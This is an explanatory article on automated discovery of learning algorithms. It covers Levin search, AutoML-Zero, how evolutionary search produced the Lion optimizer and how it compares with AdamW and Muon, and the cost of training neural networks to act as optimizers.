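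Levin search is especially slow at finding learning algorithms, because checking one candidate takes a whole training run. It also starts each new problem from scratch. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* avoids starting over by permanently storing the program that solves each task. For the next task, it spends half of its time on programs that begin with the stored one and half on fresh programs. Fresh programs can copy and edit stored code and change the probabilities with which the search tries further instructions.

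Schmidhuber tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Thirty disks take over a billion moves, but a very short program that calls itself can generate them. With 71 instructions to choose from, the method could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then had the method start with an easier task, writing any number of ones followed by the same number of twos. The method found a general solution to that task in about 0.3 days, and two to three days later it found a program that solved the puzzle for any number of disks.

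The first three instructions of that program raise the probability of every instruction in the stored solution. This increased the probability of finding a Hanoi solver from $4.5 \times 10^{-14}$ to $9.3 \times 10^{-11}$, or from 44 bits to 33. Schmidhuber also calculated that if he had supplied only the instructions the solver needs, its probability would have been $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, or 20 bits. The choice of primitive operations could therefore have saved 24 bits, compared with the 11 saved by experience with an earlier task.

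### Measured densities in AutoML-Zero

Real and Liang measured the density of solutions for some very simple learning tasks. They generated random programs, tested them on regression problems with eight input numbers, and accepted a program if its error was lower than that of a hand-designed reference. When the correct answer was a weighted sum of the inputs, the reference was linear regression trained by gradient descent, and about one random program in $10^7$ beat it. The lowest density they report for a trivial task is the one in $10^{12}$ mentioned earlier.

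These densities correspond to about 23 and 40 bits, so a random program is acceptable about as often as 23 or 40 coin tosses all come up heads. At 10,000 programs a second, one core would need about 17 minutes per success in the first case and three years in the second.

Both figures come from a favorable search space. As in the backpropagation experiment, Real and Liang allowed only the necessary operations and fixed the number of instructions, because random search would otherwise have found nothing. For one type of task, for example, the Learn function could use five operations, compared with 58 in the main experiment. If every instruction needs one particular operation, the longer list adds another 3.5 bits per instruction, or 14 bits for four instructions. The actual increase may be smaller, since different operations can sometimes do the same job. But the open space also has more memory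 slots and doesn't fix the program's length, so the density of working algorithms must be lower there, though nobody knows by how much.

For tasks that require a neural network, solutions were too sparse for random search to find any, even in the restricted space, so there is no measured density for programs that train a network.

### The length of two discovered programs

Published figures also make it possible to compare the length of a discovered program with the number of candidates the search tried. The two calculations below are rough estimates that the researchers did not report as results.

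AutoML-Zero's best image classifier has 16 instructions in its cleaned-up form. Naming one of 58 operations takes almost 6 bits, and naming each memory slot takes between 1.6 and 3.8 bits, so a typical instruction takes about 15 bits and the program about 240. Adding up the instructions one by one gives about 215 bits. Both totals exclude the constants. The search ran on 10,000 cores for five days. At 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second per core, it made between $9 \times 10^{12}$ and $4 \times 10^{13}$ trials, or $2^{43}$ to $2^{45}$. Real and Liang ran the experiment 20 times, which raises the exponent by only about four.

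Lion, the optimizer found by program search, has six statements in its final form. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* estimates the number of possible programs by multiplying the choices available at every statement. If each statement picks one of $F$ functions and fills $a$ arguments from $V$ variables, then $l$ statements allow

$$\left(F\,V^{a}\right)^{l}$$

different programs. With 45 functions, six variables and two arguments each, this gives $45^6 \times 6^{12}$, or about $2^{64}$, before constants. The formula leaves out the choice of variable in which each statement stores its result, which would add another 16 bits. One run of the search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, or about $2^{18}$. It tested only 20,000 to 30,000 of them, because the rest duplicated earlier ones.

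A blind search of this size would have had almost no chance of finding either program. The shortfall is about 195 bits for the image classifier and at least 46 bits for Lion. Part of it comes from counting only one exact program, and the rest must be explained by how the search works.

### Many programs with the same behavior

The 240 bits describe one way of writing the program. Renaming a memory slot throughout the program changes its text but not its behavior. The input, the label and the prediction have fixed slots, but the program can use any five of the other 13 vector slots, any four of the other six scalar slots, and the three matrix slots in any order. These choices give over 300 million equivalent versions, which takes 28 bits off the estimate. Some instructions can also swap places, and a longer program can contain any number of instructions that do nothing. There may also be many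 programs that behave differently but are just as accurate, since 13 of AutoML-Zero's 20 runs produced a program that beat a simple neural network.

Kronberger, Olivetti de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, counted duplicates in a space small enough to list completely, with formulas built from one input variable, six operators and adjustable constants. For example, $p_1(x + p_2)$ and $p_1x + p_2$ are duplicates because each can match the other by changing its constants. With at most ten symbols, they found 80,407 distinct formulas and about 50 times as many ways of writing them. With at most 12 symbols, there were over a million distinct formulas, and the number of versions per formula grew exponentially with length.

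These duplicates help some solutions more than others. A constant can be written in many ways, such as $p_1 + p_2$ or $p_1/p_2^{p_3}$, whereas a complicated formula has few versions. Kronberger and colleagues cite earlier work by Hu, Banzhaf and Ochoa, who found that evolution has more difficulty finding complex behaviors because fewer programs produce them. A good learning algorithm may therefore have far more versions than its bit count implies, but still fewer than most of the useless programs around it. Measured densities are more reliable than bit counts here because random sampling automatically accounts for every version.

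### Partial successes and mutations without effect

Equivalent programs can't explain the whole shortfall. Evolution, unlike Levin search, also makes use of programs that solve only part of a problem. If each of the 16 instructions improved the score as soon as it was in place, the search could find them one at a time in about $2^{15}$ trials each, or $16 \times 2^{15}$ (about half a million) in total. If the instructions only helped in pairs, the total would be $2^{33}$, and if they only helped in groups of three, about $2^{47}$. The number of trials AutoML-Zero actually used lies between the last two figures. This model is crude, since it ignores equivalent programs and the many mutations that do damage, but it illustrates that the number of trials depends much more on the largest step that has to happen all at once than on the total length of the program.

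The fixed linear models and the faulty gradient descent that appeared early in AutoML-Zero's run were partial successes of this kind. Real and Liang call such intermediate discoveries "stepping stones" and say they explain evolution's advantage over random search.

AutoML-Zero also keeps mutations that have no effect at first. If one mutation writes random noise to an unused slot and a later mutation makes another instruction read from that slot, the program can then add noise to its inputs. A search that kept only improvements would need both mutations at once.

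Researchers describe this situation as a fitness landscape. *The Road to VEGAS* (2012) defines a landscape as a set of candidate solutions, a rule for which of them are neighbors, and a score for each, which can be pictured as height. In program search, neighbors are programs that differ by one mutation. Two neighbors with the same score are neutral, and a connected group of equally scored programs is a neutral network. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) describes the whole space as a series of neutral networks at different levels. A few programs in each network, known as portals, are one mutation away from a better level. By drifting through a network, a search can reach a portal several mutations away from where it started.

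The search that found Lion was designed to rely on such drift. Each mutation changed only one statement, so the researchers let programs carry redundant statements that might serve as intermediate steps towards a larger change. By the end of a run, about 70% of all statements were redundant. This redundancy also led to repetition, with 89% of the programs behaving identically to earlier ones. The search detected these duplicates and skipped testing them, which reduced the computation needed by a factor of about ten.

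Researchers still disagree about whether neutral mutations help overall. Kronberger and colleagues summarize work on both sides, and their own results fit either view. When they limited an evolutionary search to formulas of up to 12 symbols, none of 50 runs got below a certain error on measurements of flow in rough pipes. With a limit of 20 symbols, the search often found formulas below that error that could be simplified to 12 symbols or fewer. The room for redundant parts seems to have helped, but the second search also had a population five times as large.

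Gillard and colleagues tested the question more directly. In one of their methods, the search keeps mutating a copy of a program until it behaves differently from its parent, and only then adds it to the population. Mutations without effect can still accumulate along the way. The results were generally better than those of ordinary evolution and never worse. This suggests that silent code provides useful raw material for later mutations, but that filling the population with programs that behave like their parents is mostly wasteful.

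### Evolution versus random search

Real and Liang compared evolution with random search on the same simple regression tasks, allowing both methods the same total number of programs. They ran evolution as many small searches of 10,000 programs each. They counted at most one acceptable program from each evolutionary search because a search could contain many copies of the same discovery, and this rule put evolution at a disadvantage.

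On linear regression, where one program in $10^7$ is acceptable, evolution was five times as efficient as random search. It needed about two million programs per success, so only about one in 200 of the small searches succeeded. Evolution's advantage grew as solutions became rarer. Real and Liang wrote in their blog post that evolution can be tens of thousands of times faster in a space where one program in $10^{12}$ is accurate. At that rate, it would need fewer than $10^8$ programs per success, which is less than 50 times as many as for linear regression, while random search would need 100,000 times as many.

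This is the best available evidence that solutions are easier to find than their density suggests. It comes from only a few closely related tasks, all linear or nearly linear. No comparison is possible on harder tasks because random search never succeeds on them.

In small, dense spaces, evolution may have no advantage over random search. Real and Liang note that in many earlier searches for network structures, experts had filled the space with so many good designs that random search did almost as well as more advanced methods. Kronberger and colleagues found that evolution did worse than random search when searching for formulas. Their random search drew from a list of different formulas without repeats, and evolution had to visit about ten times as many formulas to reach the same chance of success. In 50 runs on each of two data sets, evolution never found the best formula in the space.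 Only 10% to 20% of the formulas it visited on the pipe-flow data were new, and about half in each generation were equivalent to a constant.

The comparison favors random search in two ways. The random search began with a complete list of different formulas, which a search for learning algorithms can't do, and it spent far more computation on fitting each formula's constants. When Kronberger and colleagues counted that computation, evolution was faster. Good solutions were also much more common than in AutoML-Zero, with between one formula in 100 and one in 10,000 coming reasonably close to the best. The two results are compatible if evolution helps only when solutions are so rare that a search has to build on partial successes.

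### How the chance of success grows with computation

Even with these advantages, whether a search for a learning algorithm succeeds depends partly on luck. Real and Liang repeated a simplified version of their image experiment many times with different numbers of processes, each running on one core. They counted a run as successful if its best program was more accurate on unseen tasks than a plain neural network trained by gradient descent. None of 100 runs succeeded with 10 processes, 10% of 100 runs succeeded with 100 processes, and 53% of 30 runs succeeded with 1,000 processes. The populations started with empty programs, but the search could use only the operations needed to build and train such a network, and each image had only 16 numbers. Reaching the same success rates in the open space, with its 58 operations, would presumably take more computation.

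The increase from 10% to 53% is about what more attempts alone would produce. If a search with 100 processes succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of ten such independent searches succeeds 65% of the time. The measured 53% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points, so there is no sign that one large search is better than ten small ones.

The search method mattered as much as the computation. With 1,000 processes using only basic evolution, no run succeeded, and exchanging programs between processes did not change this by itself. Adding duplicate detection raised the success rate to 13%, a second data set raised it to 27%, and stopping poor candidates early raised it to 53%.

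In another test, each search took about 12 hours, and programs could have at most 41 instructions in total. Real and Liang ran each setting 100 times and recorded how often the search beat logistic regression, which is a linear method, and how often it beat a neural network:

| Processes | Basic evolution beat logistic regression | Full method beat logistic regression | Full method beat the network |
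|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 7% | 23% | 3% |
| 100 | 26% | 59% | 11% |

Basic evolution did not beat the network at any of these scales. Against logistic regression, the full method with 10 processes did about as well as basic evolution with 100, so the improvements helped roughly as much as a tenfold increase in computation. Beating the network was far harder than beating logistic regression, although a two-layer network is only a few instructions longer than a linear model.

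### Starting from a known solution

A warm start further reduces the search needed by supplying part of the solution. The search for Lion started from a short version of AdamW, and four of Lion's six statements appear in that program, apart from their constants. These four update the momentum, compute the weight decay, add it to the update and multiply by the learning rate. By the formula above, the two remaining statements account for about 21 of the full 64 bits, which is much closer to the $2^{18}$ programs that a run generates. As with Schmidhuber's stored solutions, this doesn't make the complete rule any less rare, because part of the search had already taken place when AdamW was developed.

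*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* also compared an evolutionary search that started from AdamW with two other searches, a random one and one that adjusted only AdamW's constants. The evolutionary search clearly beat both, even though each had four times as much computation. In a separate test of over two million random programs, the best was significantly worse than AdamW.

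## How was the Lion optimizer found, and how good is it?

In 2023 a team from Google and the University of California, Los Angeles published Lion, an optimizer that an evolutionary search had built from basic mathematical functions. AutoML-Zero's best program had beaten only simple competitors on small images. The Lion team wanted to replace AdamW for training large models, so it gave its search much more to start from than AutoML-Zero had: a neural network to train, a supplied gradient, and AdamW as the first program.

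### An earlier search with fixed ingredients

Google researchers had searched for optimizers before. In *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network, called the controller, to write update formulas. In each round, the controller chooses, in order, two ingredients, a function to apply to each, and a function to combine the results. The output is either the finished update or a new ingredient for another round, up to a maximum of four rounds. The controller can write Adam's update in one round by choosing $\hat m$ and $\hat v$, leaving $\hat m$ unchanged, taking the square root of $\hat v$, and dividing $\hat m$ by the result.

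The system scored each formula by briefly trying seven learning rates, then using the formula to train a small image classifier for five passes through the data. The classifier's accuracy on held-out images was the reward, and reinforcement learning made the controller more likely to repeat choices that had earned high rewards. A search took about a day on 100 ordinary processors. The ingredients included ready-made running averages, the signs of the gradient and of its average, and the complete Adam update. Bello and colleagues used only some of the ingredients at a time, which left between a million and 100 billion possible rules, so specifying one rule takes about 20 to 37 bits.

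Many of the good formulas contained the product $\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(m)$, which is 1 when the gradient and its running average point the same way and −1 when they don't. Bello and colleagues named two rules built on it:

$$\text{PowerSign: } e^{\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(m)}\, g, \qquad \text{AddSign: } \big(1+\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\big)\, g.$$

PowerSign multiplies the gradient by 2.72 if the two agree and by 0.37 if they disagree. AddSign doubles the gradient or ignores it.

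Both rules worked on networks much larger than the one used in the search. PowerSign raised the accuracy of a classifier designed for phones from 73.5% to 73.9%, and the score of Google's translation system from 24.5 to 25.0. With a decaying learning rate, though, the new rules only matched plain gradient descent on a larger image network. Adam did better than PowerSign on a small language modeling test, with a perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word) of 63.3 compared with 64.8. Bello and colleagues had tuned the settings for that test with Adam, which may have put their own rules at a disadvantage.

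*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced Lion, attributes the limited success of such searches to their fixed ingredients and small formulas. In the 2017 search, the running average of the gradient always had a decay rate of 0.9, so no formula could change what the optimizer stored between steps, which is where Lion's main novelty lies.

### Searching from AdamW

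A candidate in the Lion search is a short program that runs once per training step. It receives the weights, the gradient, the current value of the learning rate schedule and two memory variables, and it returns the update and the new values of the memory variables. AdamW also stores two variables, so no candidate can need more memory than AdamW.

Most of the functions that a statement can call are standard ones, such as the sine or the square root. An exception is $\mathrm{interp}(x, y, a) = (1-a)x + ay$, which mixes two inputs in a single call and so keeps programs shorter. The researchers also tried loops, conditional statements and functions defined within the programs, but left them out because they did not improve the results.

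The search begins with 1,000 copies of AdamW, without its bias correction and $\epsilon$. It uses regularized evolution like AutoML-Zero, but picks each parent from two randomly drawn programs instead of ten, so a mediocre program has a better chance of becoming a parent. A mutation inserts a statement, deletes one, or changes one argument. Since the arguments include constants, the search tunes a rule's settings while it changes the rule.

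A test takes up to 20 minutes on one of Google's AI chips, far longer than in AutoML-Zero. It is therefore worth some effort to avoid pointless tests. Before running a candidate, the search goes through the code with stand-ins in place of the real numbers, which the researchers call abstract execution. It does this for three purposes:

- With stand-ins that contain only the type and shape of each value, it finds statements that would fail. If a mutated program is invalid, the search mutates the parent again until it gets a valid one. In early experiments without this check, invalid programs overwhelmed the search.
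- With a code number for each input and function, it computes a code number for the whole calculation. If an earlier program had the same number, the candidate gets the stored score. AutoML-Zero had to run a program on a few examples to recognize a duplicate, which this method avoids. On the other hand, it treats $x \cdot x$ and $\mathrm{square}(x)$ as different calculations.
- By recording which statements each result depends on, it finds the statements that have no effect on the output and skips them.

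The stored scores account for the tenfold saving described earlier.

The search used two kinds of proxy task. For images, a three-layer network was trained on a tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. For text, a two-layer network with a vocabulary of 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) was trained to predict the next token. Each search run used 100 chips for three days. Runs from the same starting point ended with very different scores, so the researchers made five runs and then started another round from the best program. The total was about 3,000 chip-days, or more than eight years on a single chip.

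### Meta-overfitting and selection on larger tasks

The researchers wanted an optimizer for training runs over 10,000 times larger than the proxy tasks. To check whether gains on the proxies carried over, they also tested programs from the search on a task about 500 times larger than the proxies. In one search run, results on the larger task began to decline 15% of the way through, while the proxy score kept rising. In another, this happened about 90% of the way through, and that run produced a better program.

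The pattern held across 50 runs. About half of them meta-overfitted early, and the rest did so at widely varying times, some very late. The later it happened, the better the run's best program did on the larger task. This is partly expected, because a run that improves for longer has more time to reach a good result. But it also means the proxy score alone can't show when a search should have stopped, or which of several finished searches produced the most useful program.

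The researchers therefore selected programs in stages. Programs that did well on the proxy task were tested on a task ten times larger, and those that beat the baseline there were tested on one 100 times larger. This saves computation because weak programs never reach the larger tasks. However, because the larger tasks were used for selection, good results on them are not independent evidence. That evidence has to come from tasks that played no part in the selection.

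As with AutoML-Zero, the search found different programs under different conditions. When the proxy task had less training data, it tended to find rules that guarded more strongly against memorizing the examples, including one that adjusts its weight decay according to how well the weights and the gradient align. Shorter searches tended to find simple variants of AdamW. One tracked squared gradients the way AdaGrad (2011) does, and another resembled AdaBelief (2020).

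### From 21 statements to six

The program that became Lion originally had 21 statements. The software identified those that did not affect the output. Removing them, with some renaming and rearranging, left 12, which people then simplified further. In the table, $g$ is the gradient, $w$ the weights, $m$ and $v$ the two memory variables, $u$ the update and $r$ the learning rate.

| Statement left after automatic removal | What the researchers did with it |
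|---|---|
| $g \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}(g, r)$ | Deleted it, with no loss of quality |
| $g \leftarrow \arcsin(g)$ | Deleted it, with no loss of quality |
| $m \leftarrow \mathrm{interp}(g, v, 0.9)$ | Kept it |
| $s \leftarrow m \cdot m$ | Merged it into a sign function |
| $v \leftarrow \mathrm{interp}(g, m, 1.109)$ | Rewrote it as an ordinary running average |
| $a \leftarrow \sqrt{s}$ | Merged it into the sign function |
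| $u \leftarrow m / a$ | Merged it into the sign function |
| $d \leftarrow 0.46\,w$ | Kept it, with an adjustable constant |
| $u \leftarrow u + d$ | Kept it |
| $r \leftarrow 0.0002\,r$ | Made it part of the learning rate |
| $m \leftarrow \cosh(u)$ | Deleted it, because the next step overwrites $m$ before using it |
| $u \leftarrow u \cdot r$ | Kept it |

Some of these changes are exact. For example, three statements amount to a sign function because they divide a number by the square root of its own square, which gives 1 or −1. AdamW divides the momentum by the square root of the average squared gradient. The search could have called a sign function directly, but this program produced one by changing the quantity under AdamW's square root. Other changes are approximate. Deleting the arcsine line changes little because the arcsine of a small number is almost the number itself (for 0.1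 it is 0.1002).

The running average changed more. Substituting the formula for $m$ into the one for $v$ gives

$$v \leftarrow -0.109\,g + 1.109\,(0.1\,g + 0.9\,v) \approx 0.002\,g + 0.998\,v.$$

The evolved program used a decay rate of 0.998, but the paper gives the rate as about 0.99, which became Lion's default. The default is therefore a rounder number that people chose. It gives the optimizer a much shorter memory, because a rate of 0.99 averages over roughly the last 100 gradients and 0.998 averages over more than 500.

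The researchers also chose to publish Lion from among several candidate programs because it was simple, saved memory, and did well on both the proxy tasks and the larger ones.

### One step of Lion

In the notation used earlier for Adam, *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, writes Lion essentially as

$$u_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t,$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(u_t) + \lambda\theta_{t-1}\big), \qquad m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t,$$

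with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. The first line mixes the stored momentum with the new gradient. Only the sign of the mixture affects the weight, and the momentum is then updated at a slower rate.

Suppose a weight is 0.5, its stored momentum is 0.02 and the new gradient is −0.3, with $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 1$. The mixture is $0.9 \times 0.02 - 0.1 \times 0.3 = -0.012$, which has the sign −1. The weight becomes $0.5 - 0.0001 \times (-1 + 0.5) = 0.50005$. The new momentum is $0.99 \times 0.02 - 0.01 \times 0.3 = 0.0168$, which is still positive and so favors lowering the weight, even though this step raised it.

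Two older human-designed rules also use signs. SignSGD takes the sign of the current gradient, and Signum takes the sign of the running average. In this example signSGD would raise the weight, as Lion does, but Signum with a decay rate of 0.99 would lower it, because its updated average is 0.0168. If the next gradient is −0.05, Lion's mixture is 0.0101, so Lion and Signum both lower the weight, while signSGD raises it again. In general, a new gradient that opposes the momentum sets the direction of Lion's step if it is more than nine times as large as the momentum, whereas for Signum it must be more than 99 times as large. Lion can therefore average over many past gradients and still react to a sudden change.

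This difference affected accuracy. The Lion team trained two image classifiers with a version of Lion that had only one decay rate, which is essentially Signum. On the larger classifier, its accuracy was 79.5% or 79.9%, depending on the decay rate, compared with 80.1% for AdamW and 80.8% for Lion. The signs, the momentum and the separate weight decay were already known, so the search mainly added a second decay rate.

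### Results reported with the discovery

The team compared Lion with AdamW or with Adafactor, a relative of Adam that needs less memory. They tuned each optimizer's learning rate and weight decay for each task.

| Task | AdamW or Adafactor | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, vision transformer (accuracy) | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| The same, with heavily altered training images | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| ImageNet, older type of network (accuracy) | 76.34% | 76.45% |
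| ImageNet, large image-and-text model not trained on its labels (accuracy) | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Image generation (distance from real images, lower is better) | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Language model with 7.5 billion weights (average on 21 tests of understanding) | 61.3 | 61.7 |

The image-and-text model beat the previous record by two percentage points. For classifiers pre-trained on a huge private image collection, Lion needed as little as a fifth of the computation to reach the same accuracy on one test. In image generation, it reached AdamW's final quality in less than half the steps.

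Results on language were mixed. On two small collections of text, Lion reached the same perplexity as AdamW 1.5 to 2 times as fast. The team then trained models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens from a much larger collection. Models trained with Lion and Adafactor had the same perplexity throughout. Those trained with Lion scored slightly higher on tests of language ability, but the team acknowledges that perplexity is arguably the more reliable measure. The team suggests that large, high-quality data sets reduce the differences between optimizers.

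Lion's performance also depends on the batch size. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and the sign function turns even a tiny gradient with the wrong sign into a full step. On an ImageNet classifier, AdamW worked best with 256 images per batch and Lion with 4,096. With 32,000 images per batch, Lion was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than AdamW, but the researchers expect it to have no advantage with batches smaller than 64.

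Lion saves memory on every task because it stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two. In one setting, this let the team train a classifier on 8 chips instead of 16. Lion's steps were also 2% to 15% faster. Lion's updates are larger, so users switching from AdamW have to reduce the learning rate, typically to a tenth. They also have to increase the weight decay by the same factor.

### What problem does Lion solve?

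Lion came out of its search without any proof that it would work in general. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, supplied a mathematical account of what it does. The group, from the University of Texas at Austin, showed that Lion with weight decay minimizes the loss under a limit on the size of every weight:

$$\min_\theta L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\theta_i| \le \frac{1}{\lambda} \ \text{ for every } i.$$

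The limit follows from a short argument. The sign moves a weight by at most $\eta$, and weight decay pulls it back towards zero by $\eta\lambda|\theta|$. Once the weight is larger than $1/\lambda$, the pull is stronger than the step. As long as $\eta\lambda \le 1$,

$$|\theta_t| - \frac{1}{\lambda} \le (1-\eta\lambda)\left(|\theta_{t-1}| - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right),$$

so any excess shrinks by at least a constant factor with each step. In an experiment with $\lambda = 10$, all the weights of an image classifier were between −0.1 and 0.1 after about 200 steps. UT Austin's *Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* points out that any sign-based update with this kind of weight decay has the same limit.

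It is harder to prove that Lion makes progress within the limit, because momentum can carry the weights uphill for a while and raise the loss. Chen and colleagues found a related quantity that never rises. With the signs used here, and with $c$ for a positive constant that depends on the settings, it is

$$H = L(\theta) + c \sum_i \big(|m_i| + \lambda\theta_i m_i\big).$$

While the weights are within the limit, no term of the sum can be negative, so $H$ is an upper bound on the loss, and lowering $H$ lowers that bound. The proof that $H$ never rises applies to an idealized version of Lion with infinitely small steps. A separate analysis covers the real algorithm.

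If $\lambda$ is small, the best weights lie within the limit and weight decay mainly speeds up training, but if $\lambda$ is too large, the limit excludes them. On a small image task, the final training loss began to rise once $\lambda$ passed about 0.56.

Chen and colleagues presented this work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. It shows that Lion is a sound method for a well-defined problem, but not that Lion should train networks faster than AdamW. The same proof covers a family of optimizers that replace the sign with other functions, including older methods such as ordinary momentum. UT Austin's page and *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* both say the family also includes Muon, the human-designed optimizer that orthogonalizes its momentum matrix. Muon with weight decay limits how far a weight matrix can stretch any input, instead of limiting each weight separately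 as Lion does.

### Independent comparisons with AdamW and Muon

Inventors of optimizers often report that theirs is twice as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) traced many such claims to a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers had copied their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. On a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW twice as fast.

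To compare eleven optimizers fairly, Wen and colleagues tuned each one's settings, one at a time, until no change helped. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so giving both the same value would have been unfair to one of them. They measured how much data each optimizer needed to reach a given loss on language models with 130 to 520 million weights. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes faster, but it fell further behind as the models grew. This is the comparison described earlier, in which Muon's lead over AdamW shrank with model size.

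Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models to compare a similar set of methods and found that Lion did better with larger batches, as its discoverers had described. On a model with 124 million weights, Lion did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens but equaled AdamW with batches of 262,000. It also beat AdamW when its learning rate rose more slowly than usual at the start of training. At 720 million weights, however, Lion fell behind AdamW even with batches of a million tokens, and it was more sensitive to the learning rate than in the smaller model.

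The two studies differ on Muon. Semenov and colleagues got their best results from AdEMAMix and MARS, two human-designed methods that build on AdamW, and ranked Muon below them. Wen and colleagues think the other group's smaller batches and less extensive tuning explain most of the difference. In both studies, Lion performs close to AdamW on small language models but compares less well on larger ones.

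Two papers from 2026 tested Lion while studying other questions. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* reports that Lion trained a small language model 1.07 times as fast as AdamW, and Muon 1.32 times as fast. *PowerStep*, which proposes a competing optimizer, compared Lion with AdamW on models with up to 8 billion weights. Lion reached almost the same loss as AdamW at the low learning rate its discoverers recommend, but became unstable at AdamW's learning rate. The original Lion paper found Lion less sensitive to its settings than AdamW, but it tested this on an image classifier, so the advantage may not carry over to language models.

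These results mostly confirm the original report's weakest result, that Lion showed no gain in perplexity on the largest text dataset. None of these four studies retested the large gains the report found on images. For language models, Lion appears to do about as well as AdamW with half the optimizer memory, provided the batches are large and the model isn't too big.

### What large models use now

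*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Muon as the first serious challenger to AdamW, which was the standard for nearly a decade. The guide lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, all large Chinese language models, as trained with Muon, and Wen and colleagues add Kimi K2, which used a variant of it. None of these models used Lion, and AdamW typically still handles some of their weights. Smaller projects have also adopted Muon. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a Portuguese language model, reports choosing the combination of Muon and AdamW after a trial on 25 billion tokens because its gradients fluctuated less than half as much from step to step.

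Muon's advantage over AdamW seems to hold at larger scales than Wen and colleagues tested, although they had extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon and SOAP, another matrix method, consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion weights trained on trillions of tokens. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, both still trained well while AdamW got worse. Muon's extra arithmetic offsets part of the gain. In *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025), Muon reached a loss 18% lower than AdamW's after the same number of steps, but each pass through the data took 1.45 times as long.

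So the best-performing new rule in wide use, Muon, was designed by a person, a year after the machine search produced Lion. The search could not have found Muon however long it ran, because none of its functions could multiply two matrices. They either worked on each number in an array separately or computed a summary of the whole array, such as its length. The Lion team acknowledged that these functions favored methods similar to the popular ones and could not express more advanced methods that use matrices. In UT Austin's formulation, Muon is Lion with a matrix version of the sign function. If the search had included that function, Muon would have been only a mutation or two away from Lion, but someone would first have had to think of including it.

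## What does it cost to train a neural network to be the optimizer?

In *VeLO* (2022), Metz, Harrison and colleagues trained a neural network at Google to act as an optimizer. The training took about 4,000 TPU-months, the amount of computation that 4,000 of Google's AI chips perform in a month. In February 2026, Moudgil and colleagues trained another such optimizer, Celo2, in 4.5 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU), and it worked on larger models than VeLO could handle. Much of the reduction in computation came from human-designed techniques built into Celo2, which left less to discover through training.

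The outer loop can improve a learned optimizer's weights gradually, instead of jumping between formulas as the search for Lion did. Most of the compute goes into working out which way to change the weights.

### Inside a learned optimizer

The network handles one weight of the model at a time, after ordinary code has computed numbers called features for that weight. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, list 39 features for a widely used design. They include the gradient, the weight's current value, running averages of the gradient with decay rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, a running average of its square, and averages of the squared gradients across the weight's row and column in its matrix. Eleven features encode how many steps the run has taken. Another is Adam's update without the bias correction, so the network could imitate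 Adam by passing on that one input.

In Celo2, the features go through two hidden layers of eight units each, and a final unit outputs the proposed step for that weight. The network runs separately on each weight, so it can train models of any size, but it has to be tiny because a model with a billion weights needs a billion runs per training step. Metz and colleagues measured VeLO's computation per weight at 46 times that of plain gradient descent. This matters less in a very large model because the rest of the training step takes so long. For a language model with 540 billion weights, they estimated an overhead of about 2%.

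### Why backpropagation fails over long training runs

The outer loop looks for the network weights $\phi$ that minimize a meta-objective, usually the average loss over a training run of $T$ steps:

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(\theta_t)\right].$$

Each $\theta_t$ depends on $\phi$ because the learned optimizer produced it. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over tasks and random starting weights. Celo2 used this version, while VeLO used only the loss at the end of the run.

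In principle, backpropagation could compute the gradient of $J$ by treating the whole training run as one very deep network. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, explain why this works badly. The program must store the state after every step, so memory grows in proportion to the length of the run. The outer loop makes only one update per complete run. Over many steps, the derivatives also tend to vanish or explode.

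A model with a single weight shows how this happens. If the loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$, gradient descent multiplies the weight by $1-\eta$ at every step, so

$$\theta_T = (1-\eta)^T\theta_0, \qquad \frac{d\theta_T}{d\eta} = -T(1-\eta)^{T-1}\theta_0.$$

With $\theta_0 = 1$ and 1,000 steps, the derivative is about $10^{-43}$ in magnitude at a learning rate of 1.9 and about $10^{44}$ at 2.1. The first is too small to be useful, and the second would make the outer loop overshoot badly. In real networks the meta-objective can also be chaotic, with near-jumps where a tiny change in $\phi$ turns a successful run into a failed one.

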